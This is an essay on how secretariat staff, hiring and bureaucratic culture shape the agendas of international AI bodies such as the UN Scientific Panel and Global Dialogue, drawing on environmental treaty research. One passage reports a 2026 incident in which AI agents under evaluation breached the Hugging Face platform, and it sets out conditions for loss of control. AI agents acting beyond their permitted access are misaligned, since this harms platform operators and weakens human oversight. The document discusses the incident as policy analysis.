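# How secretariat staff and careers shape the agenda of international AI bodies

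## Secretariats, agendas and the international bodies that deal with AI

A secretariat is the staff who serve an international body, as distinct from its member governments and the outside experts it appoints. They draft texts, prepare meetings, suggest topics and look for experts. The Secretariat of the United Nations (UN) is the best-known example, but nearly every treaty organisation, technical union and scientific panel has one. A secretariat may have thousands of permanent officials or a few people on loan from elsewhere.

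Since 2023 governments have set up several international bodies to deal with artificial intelligence (AI) without agreeing on the bodies' main purpose. Some want them to concentrate on possible catastrophes from the most advanced systems. Others care more about bringing skills, computing power and useful applications to countries that have little of them. In July 2026 the chairs of the first UN-wide meeting on AI noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

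Governments will formally settle the agenda, but secretariat staff write many of the papers that governments argue over. Staff bring their training, their habits and some thought for their next job to that work. Researchers have studied this kind of influence for decades in older international organisations, but it is much less clear how much of it carries over to the AI bodies and in which direction it pushes them.

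### Why it matters who holds the pen

A body's agenda is the list of problems it works on, the order it puts them in and how it describes them. The description can matter as much as the list. For example, two bodies may both work on "AI safety" while one studies autonomous systems that escape human control and the other studies chatbots that mislead patients.

The people with formal authority over the AI bodies have little time to spend on them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civic groups, lasts two days at most. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first one in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Its scientific counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed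 in February 2026. The Panel produced its first report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). With so many contributors and so little time, someone, often an official, has to keep the outline, merge the comments and propose what goes in the summary. The Panel has tried to limit officials' influence by making its drafting staff answer to the experts on content.

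Governments have acted as if it matters who drafts the reports. The former negotiator Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recounts that they wanted UN staff to give the Panel administrative and logistical help but to stay out of its reports and working procedures. They were also unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), preferring to draw on the many UN entities that work on AI. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, so this account comes from a participant with sympathies in the negotiations. ODET still coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with colleagues from other entities.

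Outside critics have also raised concerns about the Panel's independence. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had left open how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They held that a body whose value lies in its independence has to show that it is independent, even if there is no evidence of interference.

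### What governments, experts and staff each decide

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, is the founding text of the Panel and the Dialogue. It divides decisions unevenly among governments, experts and staff.

Governments create the bodies and set their limits. They gave the Panel 40 members with three-year terms, asked it for one report a year that informs policy without prescribing any, and excluded military AI from its scope. They also wrote the Dialogue's seven topics, starting with the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, followed by capacity gaps in developing countries. Yet they introduced the list by defining the Dialogue's purpose as helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) and closing digital divides. Officials preparing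 a programme could therefore justify giving priority to safety, based on the order of the topics, or to development, based on the stated purpose.

Two ambassadors, one from a developed and one from a developing country, chair each Dialogue, identify its main topics and draft its summary. The chairs of the second Dialogue, on 3–4 May 2027, will also consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Panel and the Dialogue. At that review, governments can renew the two bodies, change their terms or let them lapse.

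Experts decide the content of the assessments. The Panel elects its own chairs, sets up working groups and issues short thematic briefs when it sees a need. Governments do not approve its text, which is unusual, according to Oweke's comparison with older bodies. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI Panel has no assembly of governments above it and had to write its own rules of procedure. This protects the experts from governments but leaves them with little guidance on procedure, and Oweke adds that most of them do not know the UN well. People who do know it are likely to fill some of that gap.

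In the resolution's only paragraph on staff, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General, the head of the UN Secretariat, to arrange appropriate support "within existing resources and mandates". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and rules out any UN review or approval of the findings. The same answer lists logistics, administration and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". The last item is broad enough that a busy panel can request a great deal.

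The choice of the 40 experts shows how the formal division works in practice. More than 2,600 people applied. According to the Inquirer, three UN entities reviewed them: ODET, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is the UN's telecoms agency, and UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 names for the 40 seats, and the Assembly appointed them. The main selection therefore took place before governments had a list to consider. An American official objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel.

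### The rules of the international civil service

The *UN Charter* of 1945 sets the basic rules for UN staff. Article 100, on independence, bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority. They must also avoid anything that might reflect on their position as officials responsible only to the organisation. Each member state undertakes to respect the international character of their work and not to try to influence them in it.

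Under Article 101 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General appoints staff following regulations set by the General Assembly. The "paramount consideration" in hiring is securing the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity, but the UN must also pay "due regard" to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. Competence therefore ranks above geography, although in most fields an employer the size of the UN can find highly qualified staff from many countries.

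AI makes it harder to recruit for both expertise and geographical breadth. According to estimates the Panel cites, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An office that wants people with first-hand experience of the most advanced systems will find most of them in a few companies and institutes. An office that recruits widely will get more people with experience of places where those systems arrive late or do not work in the local language. Both policies fit Article 101, but they would produce rather different secretariats.

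Article 100 prohibits instructions, but it cannot prevent officials from being influenced by assumptions they picked up in a ministry, a laboratory or a development agency. It also does not apply everywhere, since ITU and UNESCO have their own constitutions and staff rules, and some AI bodies are outside the UN system.

### How people come to work there

The classic way into a secretariat is through a regular post. Members' compulsory dues pay for these posts, and the organisation's governing body approves them. They are the most secure posts but the hardest to create because each new one adds to the costs that all members share.

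An extra-budgetary post depends on voluntary contributions from governments or foundations. An office can create one quickly if it finds a donor, and the post usually lasts as long as the funding does. Donors generally give for a particular purpose, so the post often reflects a donor's priority before anyone has applied for it.

In a secondment, a government, institute or company lends an employee to another organisation for a limited time. The host organisation gets skills it could not otherwise afford, and the person normally expects to return to their employer. The UN also has "gratis personnel", whom a government or another organisation supplies without charge, and junior professional officers, early-career staff whose posts a sponsoring government pays for.

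A consultant is contracted for a defined task, such as drafting a chapter or running a survey, and is not a member of staff. Consultants can write a large part of a document and leave before governments discuss it.

The mix matters for the UN's AI work because that work receives very little regular funding. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that the UN allocated no new regular budget to the Dialogue, which therefore relies on voluntary contributions and on what existing offices can spare. The General Assembly invited contributions from states, companies and foundations on condition that the UN makes them public. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reported concern among experts that the secretariat would depend on such contributions, including from technology firms. The Panel's first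 report listed the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, as its donors, and no AI company.

### Two ways to frame AI

The frontier-risk framing treats AI mainly as a possible source of catastrophe, through misuse or loss of human control of "frontier" models, the most capable ones at a given time. This framing leads to agenda items such as a common method for testing these models before and after release. Camelli and de Mooij propose one for the UN, with shared risk categories, minimum transparency requirements and thresholds beyond which developers would have to disclose information.

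Another possible priority is investigating incidents. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio explains that people can lose control when an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, can act on it, and works in surroundings that do not stop it. All three conditions were present in the breach. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents. The argument for putting such work first is that the damage from a loss of control could be irreversible, and proof of the danger may come too late to be useful.

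The development-and-access framing treats AI chiefly as a benefit that is unevenly shared, so the main task is to spread skills, computing power and the use of AI. Typical agenda items are shared computing and training. Camelli and de Mooij's version of shared computing would link regional hubs, common access to computing power, data sets in many languages and a voluntary trust fund. On training, resolution 79/325 explicitly mentions high-performance computing skills for developing countries, along with access to AI applications.

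According to ITU figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no major computing hub. Camelli and de Mooij also count 118 countries that take no part in the existing international initiatives on AI governance. AI will affect people in those countries whether or not the worst fears about it come true, and a programme that overlooks them has little claim to represent the world.

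The safety and development framings overlap most clearly in testing. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A laboratory that let a poorer state test AI systems would need computers, trained people and data in local languages, all of which also serve development, and it would use them to look for dangerous behaviour. UN staff have been aware of this overlap for some time. Officials from more than 40 UN entities prepared the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), which calls for a "dual action" approach that addresses safety risks and opportunities for sustainable development together.

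The overlap is limited. Building a data set in Wolof and training people in Dakar are separate tasks from keeping autonomous agents under control and writing disclosure rules for a handful of laboratories. Even a testing laboratory's work could depend on which office designs it. One office might have it check whether a medical chatbot is accurate in the local language, and another whether a model helps people build weapons. A secretariat with few staff and little money can put one kind of work first only by postponing the other.

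### The bodies in December 2026

Governments' interest in AI has grown fast. In the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The same week, the Security Council held its first briefing on frontier AI risk, where the White House science adviser warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

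Outside the UN, the host country often shapes what an AI summit emphasises. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, traces the focus of the AI summits from frontier risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to investment and adoption in Paris in 2025 and the concerns of the Global South in New Delhi in 2026. The Swiss summit of 2027 looks likely to return to safety. The Seoul summit of 2024 produced a commitment to link AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Britain commissioned the separate International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

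China's main contribution is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. This places it nearer to development and access, although the agreement also refers to safe AI. The signatories promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, but those purposes don't include Article 100, the Charter's rule on staff independence, so the promise leaves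 open how independent WAICO's officials will be.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI policies. Its entry on the UN Panel, *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (OECD, 2026), is a small example of the usual division of labour. A national contact point added the entry on 13 May 2026, and an OECD analyst revised it four days later.

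| Body | Who hosts the staff | Who pays | What it produces | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | ODET, with staff from ITU, UNESCO and other UN entities | Existing UN resources; gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Annual report, thematic briefs | The Panel |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | ODET | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Annual meeting, chairs' summary | Chatham House; Camelli and de Mooij |
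| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | ITU and UNESCO, which lead it jointly | The UN entities that take part | Joint papers by UN staff | UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination |
| WAICO | Headquarters in Shanghai | No budget in the reports of the signing | Founding agreement, July 2026 | People's Daily |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain, as commissioning government | Britain | Scientific report on advanced AI; first full edition January 2025 | UK government |
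| Network of AI safety institutes | The national institutes | Their governments | Cooperation among testing bodies | Oweke |
| AI summits | The host government, a new one each time | The host government | Declarations and pledges | Oweke |
| OECD work on AI policy | OECD | OECD member countries | Policy database for more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | OECD |

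## How staff without a vote influence an agenda

Staff of the international AI bodies have no vote on what those bodies decide. Most secretariats have no vote either, but researchers have traced committees, treaty passages and lines of work back to their staff. Much of the evidence comes from environmental treaties, because scholars have spent more than two decades interviewing the officials who run them. Those officials do a similar job to staff at the AI bodies, preparing meetings and texts for governments that disagree.

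### Why governments lose some control when they delegate

The usual starting point is the delegation argument, which holds that governments hand a task to a secretariat when they cannot manage it by coordinating among themselves. Their instructions cannot cover every case, and staff who work on a subject all year tend to know more about it than delegates who attend for a week. Checking the staff's work takes time, and correcting it requires governments to agree on what went wrong. Staff therefore have discretion, meaning room to act on their own judgement before member states notice, object or overrule them.

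Researchers call it shirking when staff use this leeway to do less than governments asked, and slippage when they use it to push policy in a direction governments did not choose. Slippage is the kind relevant to agendas.

How much discretion staff have depends partly on member governments. In the *Introduction* to *International Public Administrations in Environmental Governance*, Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024) collect the conditions that earlier scholars proposed. Staff have more discretion when members deal with them separately, because staff can then side with the governments they agree with. They have less when one or a few states hold most of the capabilities that matter for an issue, and when powerful members care about the issue. This suggests that an AI body's staff would have more discretion over a training programme than over a text on frontier models, which the US and Chinese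 governments would both read closely.

Jörgens and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Treaty Secretariats as Attention-Seeking Bureaucracies*, think the delegation argument is wrong about what is scarce while governments are still choosing which problems to address. Delegates to treaty talks are mostly civil servants themselves, supported by ministries and sometimes hired experts, so staff rarely know much that delegates could not find out. But delegates lack the time to read everything that researchers, campaigners and other organisations send them, and an official who holds information back will lose their attention to somebody who offers it. On this view, staff gain influence by getting governments to notice their description of a problem, often openly.

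Both accounts are probably right about different kinds of work. Private knowledge matters more when staff run operations on the ground, as those at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) do, and attention matters more when they help to write an agenda. The AI bodies do little except write documents and hold meetings, so attention probably explains their staff's influence better for now.

### What control of the text is worth

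The standard agenda-setter model shows how much a drafter can gain when members must accept or reject a text as it stands. Suppose an AI body's agenda lies on a scale from 0 (work only on access) to 100 (work only on frontier risk), and the status quo is 20. Three members prefer 30, 50 and 80. Staff write one proposal, and if it fails, the agenda stays at 20. Each member accepts any proposal that is at least as close to their preferred agenda as 20 is.

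The member that wants 30 is 10 points away from the status quo of 20, so it accepts anything from 20 to 40. The member that wants 50 accepts anything from 20 to 80, and the member that wants 80 accepts anything from 20 up. In general, a member that wants *m*, where *m* is above 20, accepts texts between 20 and 2*m* − 20.

Under consensus, all three members have to agree, so only texts from 20 to 40 pass. Staff who want 70 therefore propose 40, the closest they can get. Staff who want 10 change nothing, because every member prefers 20 to anything lower. Under a two-thirds vote, two members are enough. The members at 50 and 80 both prefer 70 to 20, so staff who want 70 can propose it and it will pass.

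The status quo matters as much as the voting rule. Suppose the body is new and would do nothing about frontier risk if talks failed, so the fallback is 0. The most reluctant member now accepts anything up to 60, so staff who want 70 can get 60 even under consensus. Staff who want 10 also do better than before. They get 10, because all three members prefer it to 0.

| What staff want | Consensus, status quo 20 | Two-thirds vote, status quo 20 | Consensus, status quo 0 |
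|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 10 | 20 (no change) | 20 (no change) | 10 |

A poor fallback thus gives staff more room in either direction, and young bodies tend to have poor fallbacks.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that members cannot amend the text. If they could amend it freely, a two-thirds vote would take the text to 50, because two of the three members prefer 50 to any other number. Under consensus, with the status quo at 20, they would end up between 30 and 40, because all three want to go at least as far as 30 and one would rather have no text than go beyond 40. Staff could then gain at most 10 points by drafting the text.

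In practice, delegates can nearly always amend a draft, so the influence staff gain by writing it depends on how hard it is to amend. A long technical text on the last night of a conference is fairly close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, while a short political declaration that ambassadors have discussed for months is much easier to change.

For the AI bodies, the model best fits the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, where governments have to agree on a text or risk losing the Panel and the Dialogue. It does not apply directly to the Dialogue's summary, which two chairs write, or to the Panel's reports, which governments do not approve. Staff who want to change those documents have to persuade the chairs or the experts.

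### Drafts, topics and experts

The best-documented case of drafting by staff is the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Well and colleagues interviewed 21 officials of the climate and biodiversity secretariats and observed the negotiations between 2014 and 2022. Before Paris, the draft decisions had grown long and barely readable. Governments would not work from one another's texts and, according to one climate official, trusted each other so little that they did not ask the chairs to write one. The official said of one passage that later went into the agreement, "The decision was entirely drafted by us".

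That is one official's account of one passage. Vulnerable countries had pressed for the best-known parts of the agreement, the 1.5°C target and the mechanism for raising national pledges over time. The French presidency and American and Chinese diplomats also helped bring governments together. Still, a secretariat's draft became attractive in this case because governments distrusted everyone else who might have written the text.

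The subject of a draft also affects how much of it survives. Staff have traditionally drafted the decisions of the biodiversity convention's conferences. Jörgens, Kolleck and Well report that governments usually amended or rewrote the drafts on heavily contested issues, but often passed those on technical issues with only minor changes. An AI body's staff could therefore expect governments to rewrite a paragraph on pausing the development of frontier models but make few changes to an annex on how to report test results, even though the annex might have more practical effect.

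Staff drafts can also have a lasting influence. In 1995 the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity produced a document on how the convention should deal with overlapping treaties. The political scientist Sikina Jinnah traces almost every tool that governments later adopted for this purpose to that document. In her book *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014), she argues more broadly that secretariats can affect how states share out resources, how they cooperate and how much power they have over one another.

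Staff can also influence an agenda by choosing topics and speakers, which is less visible than drafting. At the 2019 climate conference in Madrid, the secretariat sponsored an event on climate change as a risk to social stability, a topic that was not on the official agenda. It invited the chair of the convention's scientific body and speakers who favoured this view, including representatives of Ghana and Germany. The event put the subject on the conference programme without a vote on whether climate was a security matter.

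Staff can turn governments' interest in an issue into a formal task for the secretariat. Biodiversity officials told Well and colleagues that when a few governments showed interest in ocean acidification or marine mining, staff looked for a reason to help one of them, which raised the issue's profile. Staff hoped that the conference of governments would confirm the issue's importance and ask the secretariat to do more. If it did, the new work had a government mandate that staff had helped bring about.

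The same sequence could happen at an AI body. Officials could help one country test a medical chatbot, or assess whether a model could assist in a cyberattack, and present the result at the next annual meeting. Governments might then ask for more such projects, and might believe the idea was their own.

Staff can also influence an agenda by proposing experts or commissioning studies. The biodiversity secretariat responded to worries about marine mining by helping with an impact assessment and inviting experts and interested groups to discuss it. The climate secretariat has less scope to bring in experts this way, because its mandate is tighter and it cannot organise workshops for only one or a few countries. Proposing experts mattered more than usual at the UN's AI Panel, because UN entities made the main selection before governments had a list to consider.

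An official who invites eight machine-learning researchers and two health economists makes some questions much more likely to come up than others, even if the experts do not say what the official expects.

### Briefings, timing and outside allies

Secretariat staff usually work most closely with the chair of a meeting. *A Special Relationship* (Depledge, 2007) describes chairs and staff in the climate talks as dependent on each other. The chair has the political authority to propose a compromise but often needs the staff's knowledge to write one, and governments would object if staff proposed one in their own name. When the chair adopts a suggestion from the staff, delegates receive it as the chair's idea.

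The biodiversity secretariat's staff wrote briefings with what they called a "choreography" for each meeting, which set out the delegations' positions, the points where talks might break down and ways to get past them. They also suggested how to frame issues and offered governments options they might accept. A good briefing saves a chair a great deal of trouble, and it also determines which compromises the chair considers first. The ambassadors who chair the Global Dialogue on AI Governance have other duties, so they may well come to rely on officials in the same way.

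Staff also talk to delegates directly. One biodiversity official described concentrating on the governments that blocked progress: "The most difficult they are, the most helpful I am". Others told hesitant governments what they would miss if they stayed outside an agreement. Countries with small ministries often receive the most help, so they may depend more on the secretariat's view of an issue.

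Even officials who try to stay neutral cannot avoid having some effect. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2024), in *More Resources – More Influence of International Bureaucracies?*, point out that how much information staff provide, and how they prepare and present it, generally has political consequences. A 200-page report on frontier risk and a four-page note on access to computing power may both be accurate, but delegates will not think the two subjects are equally well understood.

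Staff can also influence an agenda through the timing of publications. Before the Paris talks, the climate secretariat used that year's meetings of the G7, the G20, the World Bank and the IMF to spread the message that climate policy was already working and brought economic benefits. Negotiators heard it from finance officials and business leaders before the talks began. The Panel's thematic briefs offer a similar opportunity, since the staff who help to prepare them can suggest publishing just before a summit or well after it. Timing is probably the hardest of these means to study, because the effect of a date is difficult to separate from the effect of the message.

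In the pre-Paris campaign, staff also built support outside the negotiating room. The climate secretariat's head met the Pope, who was preparing an encyclical on the environment, and publicly thanked cities, companies and investors for their climate policies while asking them for more. Staff wanted these groups to press governments. Researchers call this orchestration, in which a secretariat works through intermediaries to change the behaviour of a group it cannot command.

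The secretariat also built lasting programmes for cities and companies. In *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies*, Hickmann, Widerberg and colleagues (2024) studied three of them through documents and 17 interviews with staff, local authorities and campaign groups. They conclude that the secretariat influenced how some of the actors involved behaved, but they do not claim that it substantially changed climate politics, and they leave open whether the programmes will have a discernible effect.

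Orchestration weakens a secretariat's legitimacy. Governments can object to a bad draft before they adopt it, but nobody votes on which companies and campaigners a secretariat promotes. In AI, the organisations best able to amplify an official's message include the laboratories that the rules would cover. Staff who worked with these laboratories to raise concern about frontier risk, or with cloud providers to widen access to computing power, would have to explain whose interests they were serving.

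Network research can show whether a secretariat is well placed to do any of this. For *Brokering Climate Action* (2020), Saerbeck, Well and colleagues sent a survey to 2,474 people from organisations involved in climate policy around the time of the Paris conference and received 769 responses, some partial. Respondents named the organisations they cooperated with closely and those that gave them trustworthy information, which produced a map of 1,021 organisations and 1,834 links between them.

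The climate secretariat ranked sixth on two measures, betweenness centrality and eigenvector centrality, and the UN Development Programme ranked first on both. Betweenness centrality counts how often an organisation lies on the shortest path between two others, so an organisation with a high score could pass on information or hold it up. Eigenvector centrality is high for organisations whose contacts are themselves well connected. Some respondents had named the climate convention, probably meaning its secretariat. When Saerbeck and colleagues merged the two entries, the secretariat moved up to first place.

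The survey also asked what kind of information people received from the secretariat. About 47 per cent of the government answers named procedural information, but 25 per cent named policy options and 16 per cent scientific or technical information, so the secretariat was also supplying substance. A related survey of people at climate and biodiversity conferences found that they trusted both secretariats for policy expertise as well as procedure.

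These results show that staff had an opportunity for influence, but not whether they used it, because the map records only who was in contact with whom. People who deal often with the secretariat may also have been more willing to answer.

### What comparisons between secretariats have found

The reference point for comparative work is Biermann and Siebenhüner's *Managers of Global Change* (2009), which contains nine detailed case studies ranging from the World Bank's environment department to the climate and desertification secretariats. *Studying the influence of international bureaucracies* (Biermann, Siebenhüner and colleagues, 2009) sets out the common framework. It distinguishes cognitive influence, which changes what people know and believe, normative influence, which shapes negotiations and rules, and executive influence, which helps countries carry out what they have agreed. The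 researchers then asked whether differences between cases were best explained by the nature of the problem, the organisation's formal set-up, or its people and procedures.

A chapter in Biermann and Pattberg's *Global Environmental Governance Reconsidered* (2012) attributes differences in secretariats' influence mainly to organisational culture, expertise and leadership, together with the type of problem. The secretariats' formal set-up explained rather little.

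The climate secretariat was the clearest example of staff kept weak by the problem they worked on. Its case study described it as living in a "straitjacket". Governments had so much at stake in energy and industrial policy that they ruled out any initiative by staff, and the staff had come to accept this as proper. The desertification secretariat, which served a treaty that rich countries cared less about, was much bolder. Its staff were pivotal in setting up a permanent committee to review how the treaty was working, although most donor countries did not want one.

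Frontier AI touches national security and the fortunes of some very large companies, so governments are likely to watch staff closely, as they do on climate. Development and access are more like desertification, where governments watch less closely. If the comparison holds, an AI secretariat could push its members further on access than on frontier risk, even if its staff cared about both equally.

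The limits on the climate secretariat later loosened. The 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen failed to produce a binding treaty, which damaged governments' confidence in the process. In the following years the staff became far more outspoken and ran the campaign before Paris. The secretariat had also grown, from about a dozen people in 1991 to around 500. Its mandate had once seemed to forbid initiative, but it turned out to permit quite a lot when governments were stuck and the secretariat had an ambitious head.

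Secretariats may also have more influence in new fields, where governments have not yet settled their views. Internet governance is the nearest precedent for AI. Jörgens, Kolleck and Well cite research on three organisations that took up the subject. UNESCO's staff developed the idea of "internet universality", the Council of Europe's staff secured more emphasis on human rights and on participation by outside groups, and the OECD's staff moved the debate towards data protection. Each secretariat steered the new subject towards its existing work.

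Christoph Knill and colleagues have tried to describe such differences as administrative styles, the informal routines that staff follow. Staff with a servant style wait for instructions and carry them out. Others behave as entrepreneurs or advocates, looking for new issues and arguing for particular solutions. Style can vary within one organisation, so the same office may be bold in proposing topics but cautious in helping governments carry out decisions.

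Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues (2024), in *Means of Bureaucratic Influence*, compared administrative styles, measured through interviews, with formal autonomy in nine secretariats. None of the nine was purely environmental, which makes the work a useful check on the treaty studies. They measured both because staff with wide powers may use few of them, while staff with a narrow mandate may stretch it, as the climate secretariat did after 2009. The study still measures only the potential for influence.

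The UN Panel's support staff have narrow formal powers, so their working style will shape the agenda more than their mandate will. A servant-style office would wait for the experts to choose the next thematic brief, while an entrepreneurial one would bring them three proposals, each with a draft outline.

### Do staff only anticipate what governments want?

Realist scholars of international relations doubt that secretariat staff have independent influence. They hold that power lies with states, and that staff anticipate what the most powerful governments want. A secretariat may write an entire text and still have no influence if it writes what its lead state, the member whose money and support matter most, would have demanded anyway.

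The agenda-setter example shows why this objection is hard to test. Staff who want 70 propose 40 under consensus because they anticipate how the member that wants 30 will respond. The result is still 10 points higher than that member would have chosen. An outsider would see a unanimous decision and no quarrel between staff and governments. They would see the same thing if the staff had no preference and had simply written down a compromise at 40. Staff can therefore anticipate what members will accept and still influence the outcome, so a lack of conflict is not evidence for or against their influence.

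Cases in which staff and powerful governments wanted different things are more informative. One is the desertification committee, which most donors opposed unsuccessfully. But donors are only some of the treaty's members, and the staff may have been helping other governments get what they wanted. If so, the staff still had influence, but they exercised it by choosing which governments to help.

The history of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives evidence both for and against staff influence. UNEP originated in the 1972 Stockholm conference, which governments had planned as a largely technical meeting. Manulak's *The Stockholm Conference and Institutional Change* (2022) traces how the conference became much larger. Visible environmental disasters had made reform seem possible, and an entrepreneurial conference secretariat under Maurice Strong gave that opportunity a focus. According to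 Resources' *Stockholm the morning after*, the conference adopted 109 recommendations that closely followed those the secretariat had worked out over the previous year and a half. This suggests that the staff had a large part in deciding what governments would discuss and adopt.

Diplomatic records of the negotiations over UNEP's design show that the United States and other powerful countries wanted the new secretariat to have as much autonomy as possible, while developing countries wanted governments to control it tightly. The powerful countries expected to influence the staff informally, so formal independence suited them. Developing countries expected to have less of that access and preferred a governing body where they had votes. The secretariat's autonomy therefore partly served the states that could most easily influence its staff.

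Even if governments cannot instruct a secretariat working on frontier AI risks, it may still depend on a few countries for its experts and its information about the most capable models. Developing countries that ask for more government control over staff may therefore be defending their own influence rather than showing hostility to expertise.

Staff sometimes work to reduce an organisation's dependence on powerful states. Johnson, in *Organizational Progeny*, notes that part of the money for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change comes through UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization, which weakens the American government's usual threat to withhold funds. Johnson finds more broadly that officials of existing organisations help design new ones and soften the controls that governments try to build in. If staff merely anticipated the wishes of powerful states, they would have little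 reason to do this.

The strongest version of the realist claim therefore looks wrong, but a weaker version still holds. Staff seem to do best when they bring together views that some governments already hold. A study of the UN's part in developing the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states must shield people from mass atrocities, similarly concluded that the Secretary-General was more likely to succeed by consolidating an emerging understanding than by taking a new direction. In the model's terms, staff can move an agenda within the range that enough members will accept, but they have very little power to move it beyond that.

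It is uncertain how often staff without a vote influence an agenda. Officials tend to hide their preferences or present them as somebody else's, and researchers have mostly studied cases where influence seemed likely. Ege, Bauer and Wagner (2021), in *How do international bureaucrats affect policy outputs?*, deliberately chose two such cases, one of them at the World Health Organization, to trace step by step how staff affected a policy. This is a sensible way to learn how influence works, but it provides little evidence of how common influence is.

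A better test would establish what staff wanted before governments stated their preferences. What staff want depends on which problems they have learned to notice and what they consider a solution.

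## Bureaucratic culture and what staff see as the problem

Bureaucratic culture is the set of assumptions that an organisation's staff share about what counts as a problem, as evidence and as a proper solution. Staff seldom write these assumptions down because they seem like common sense. *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) uses a scheme by the organisational theorist Edgar Schein that distinguishes what outsiders can see (such as statutes and manuals), the values an organisation professes and the assumptions its staff actually work by. Those assumptions tend to come out when ordinary employees explain how they do their jobs.

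Bureaucratic culture differs from an organisation's mandate, which is what governments have formally asked it to do and which staff can read in several ways. Culture also differs from individual opinion. An official may privately think an office has its priorities wrong and still write the usual memo, because colleagues would find any other memo odd.

States exert pressure through threats or favours. The United States and China account for 45 per cent of the annual budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries are using nuclear material for weapons. Both have increasingly paid late. In *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Carlson and Tilemann (2026) call this bullying behaviour that could distort the agency's priorities. An official who drops a topic for fear of losing such a contribution is giving way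 to pressure, but culture can also keep officials from ever thinking of a topic, because it does not look like part of their job. Safer funding would help only with the first problem.

### What staff do with their authority

The delegation argument can't predict how staff will depart from governments' wishes, because it has no way of working out what staff want. Many officials at NATO, the Western military alliance, opposed its expansion in the 1990s, contrary to the usual guess that officials want bigger budgets and more territory. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore try to fill this gap by looking at the professions and routines inside an organisation, which they think shape staff's goals as well as their methods.

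In their account, staff have authority because they apply general rules and have expertise and information that others lack. Both sources of authority make officials look like neutral servants, which is partly why people defer to them. The World Bank's expertise has given it far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest.

Staff use this authority to sort the world into categories. Classifying someone as a "refugee" or an "economic migrant" can determine whether that person gets protection, and the UN refugee agency's staff play a large part in that classification. According to Barnett and Finnemore, these officials also came to see refugees as powerless by definition, so they did not think they had to consult refugees about sending them home.

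Staff can also settle what a broad word means. After the Cold War, officials in several organisations argued that "security" covered poverty, environmental damage and abuse by one's own government as well as invasion. This drew attention to different threats and gave different officials a reason to act. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore apply the argument to the IMF, the refugee agency and the UN Secretariat's failure to recommend intervention early in the Rwandan genocide. They note that officials tend to describe problems and remedies in ways that give their own organisation more to do.

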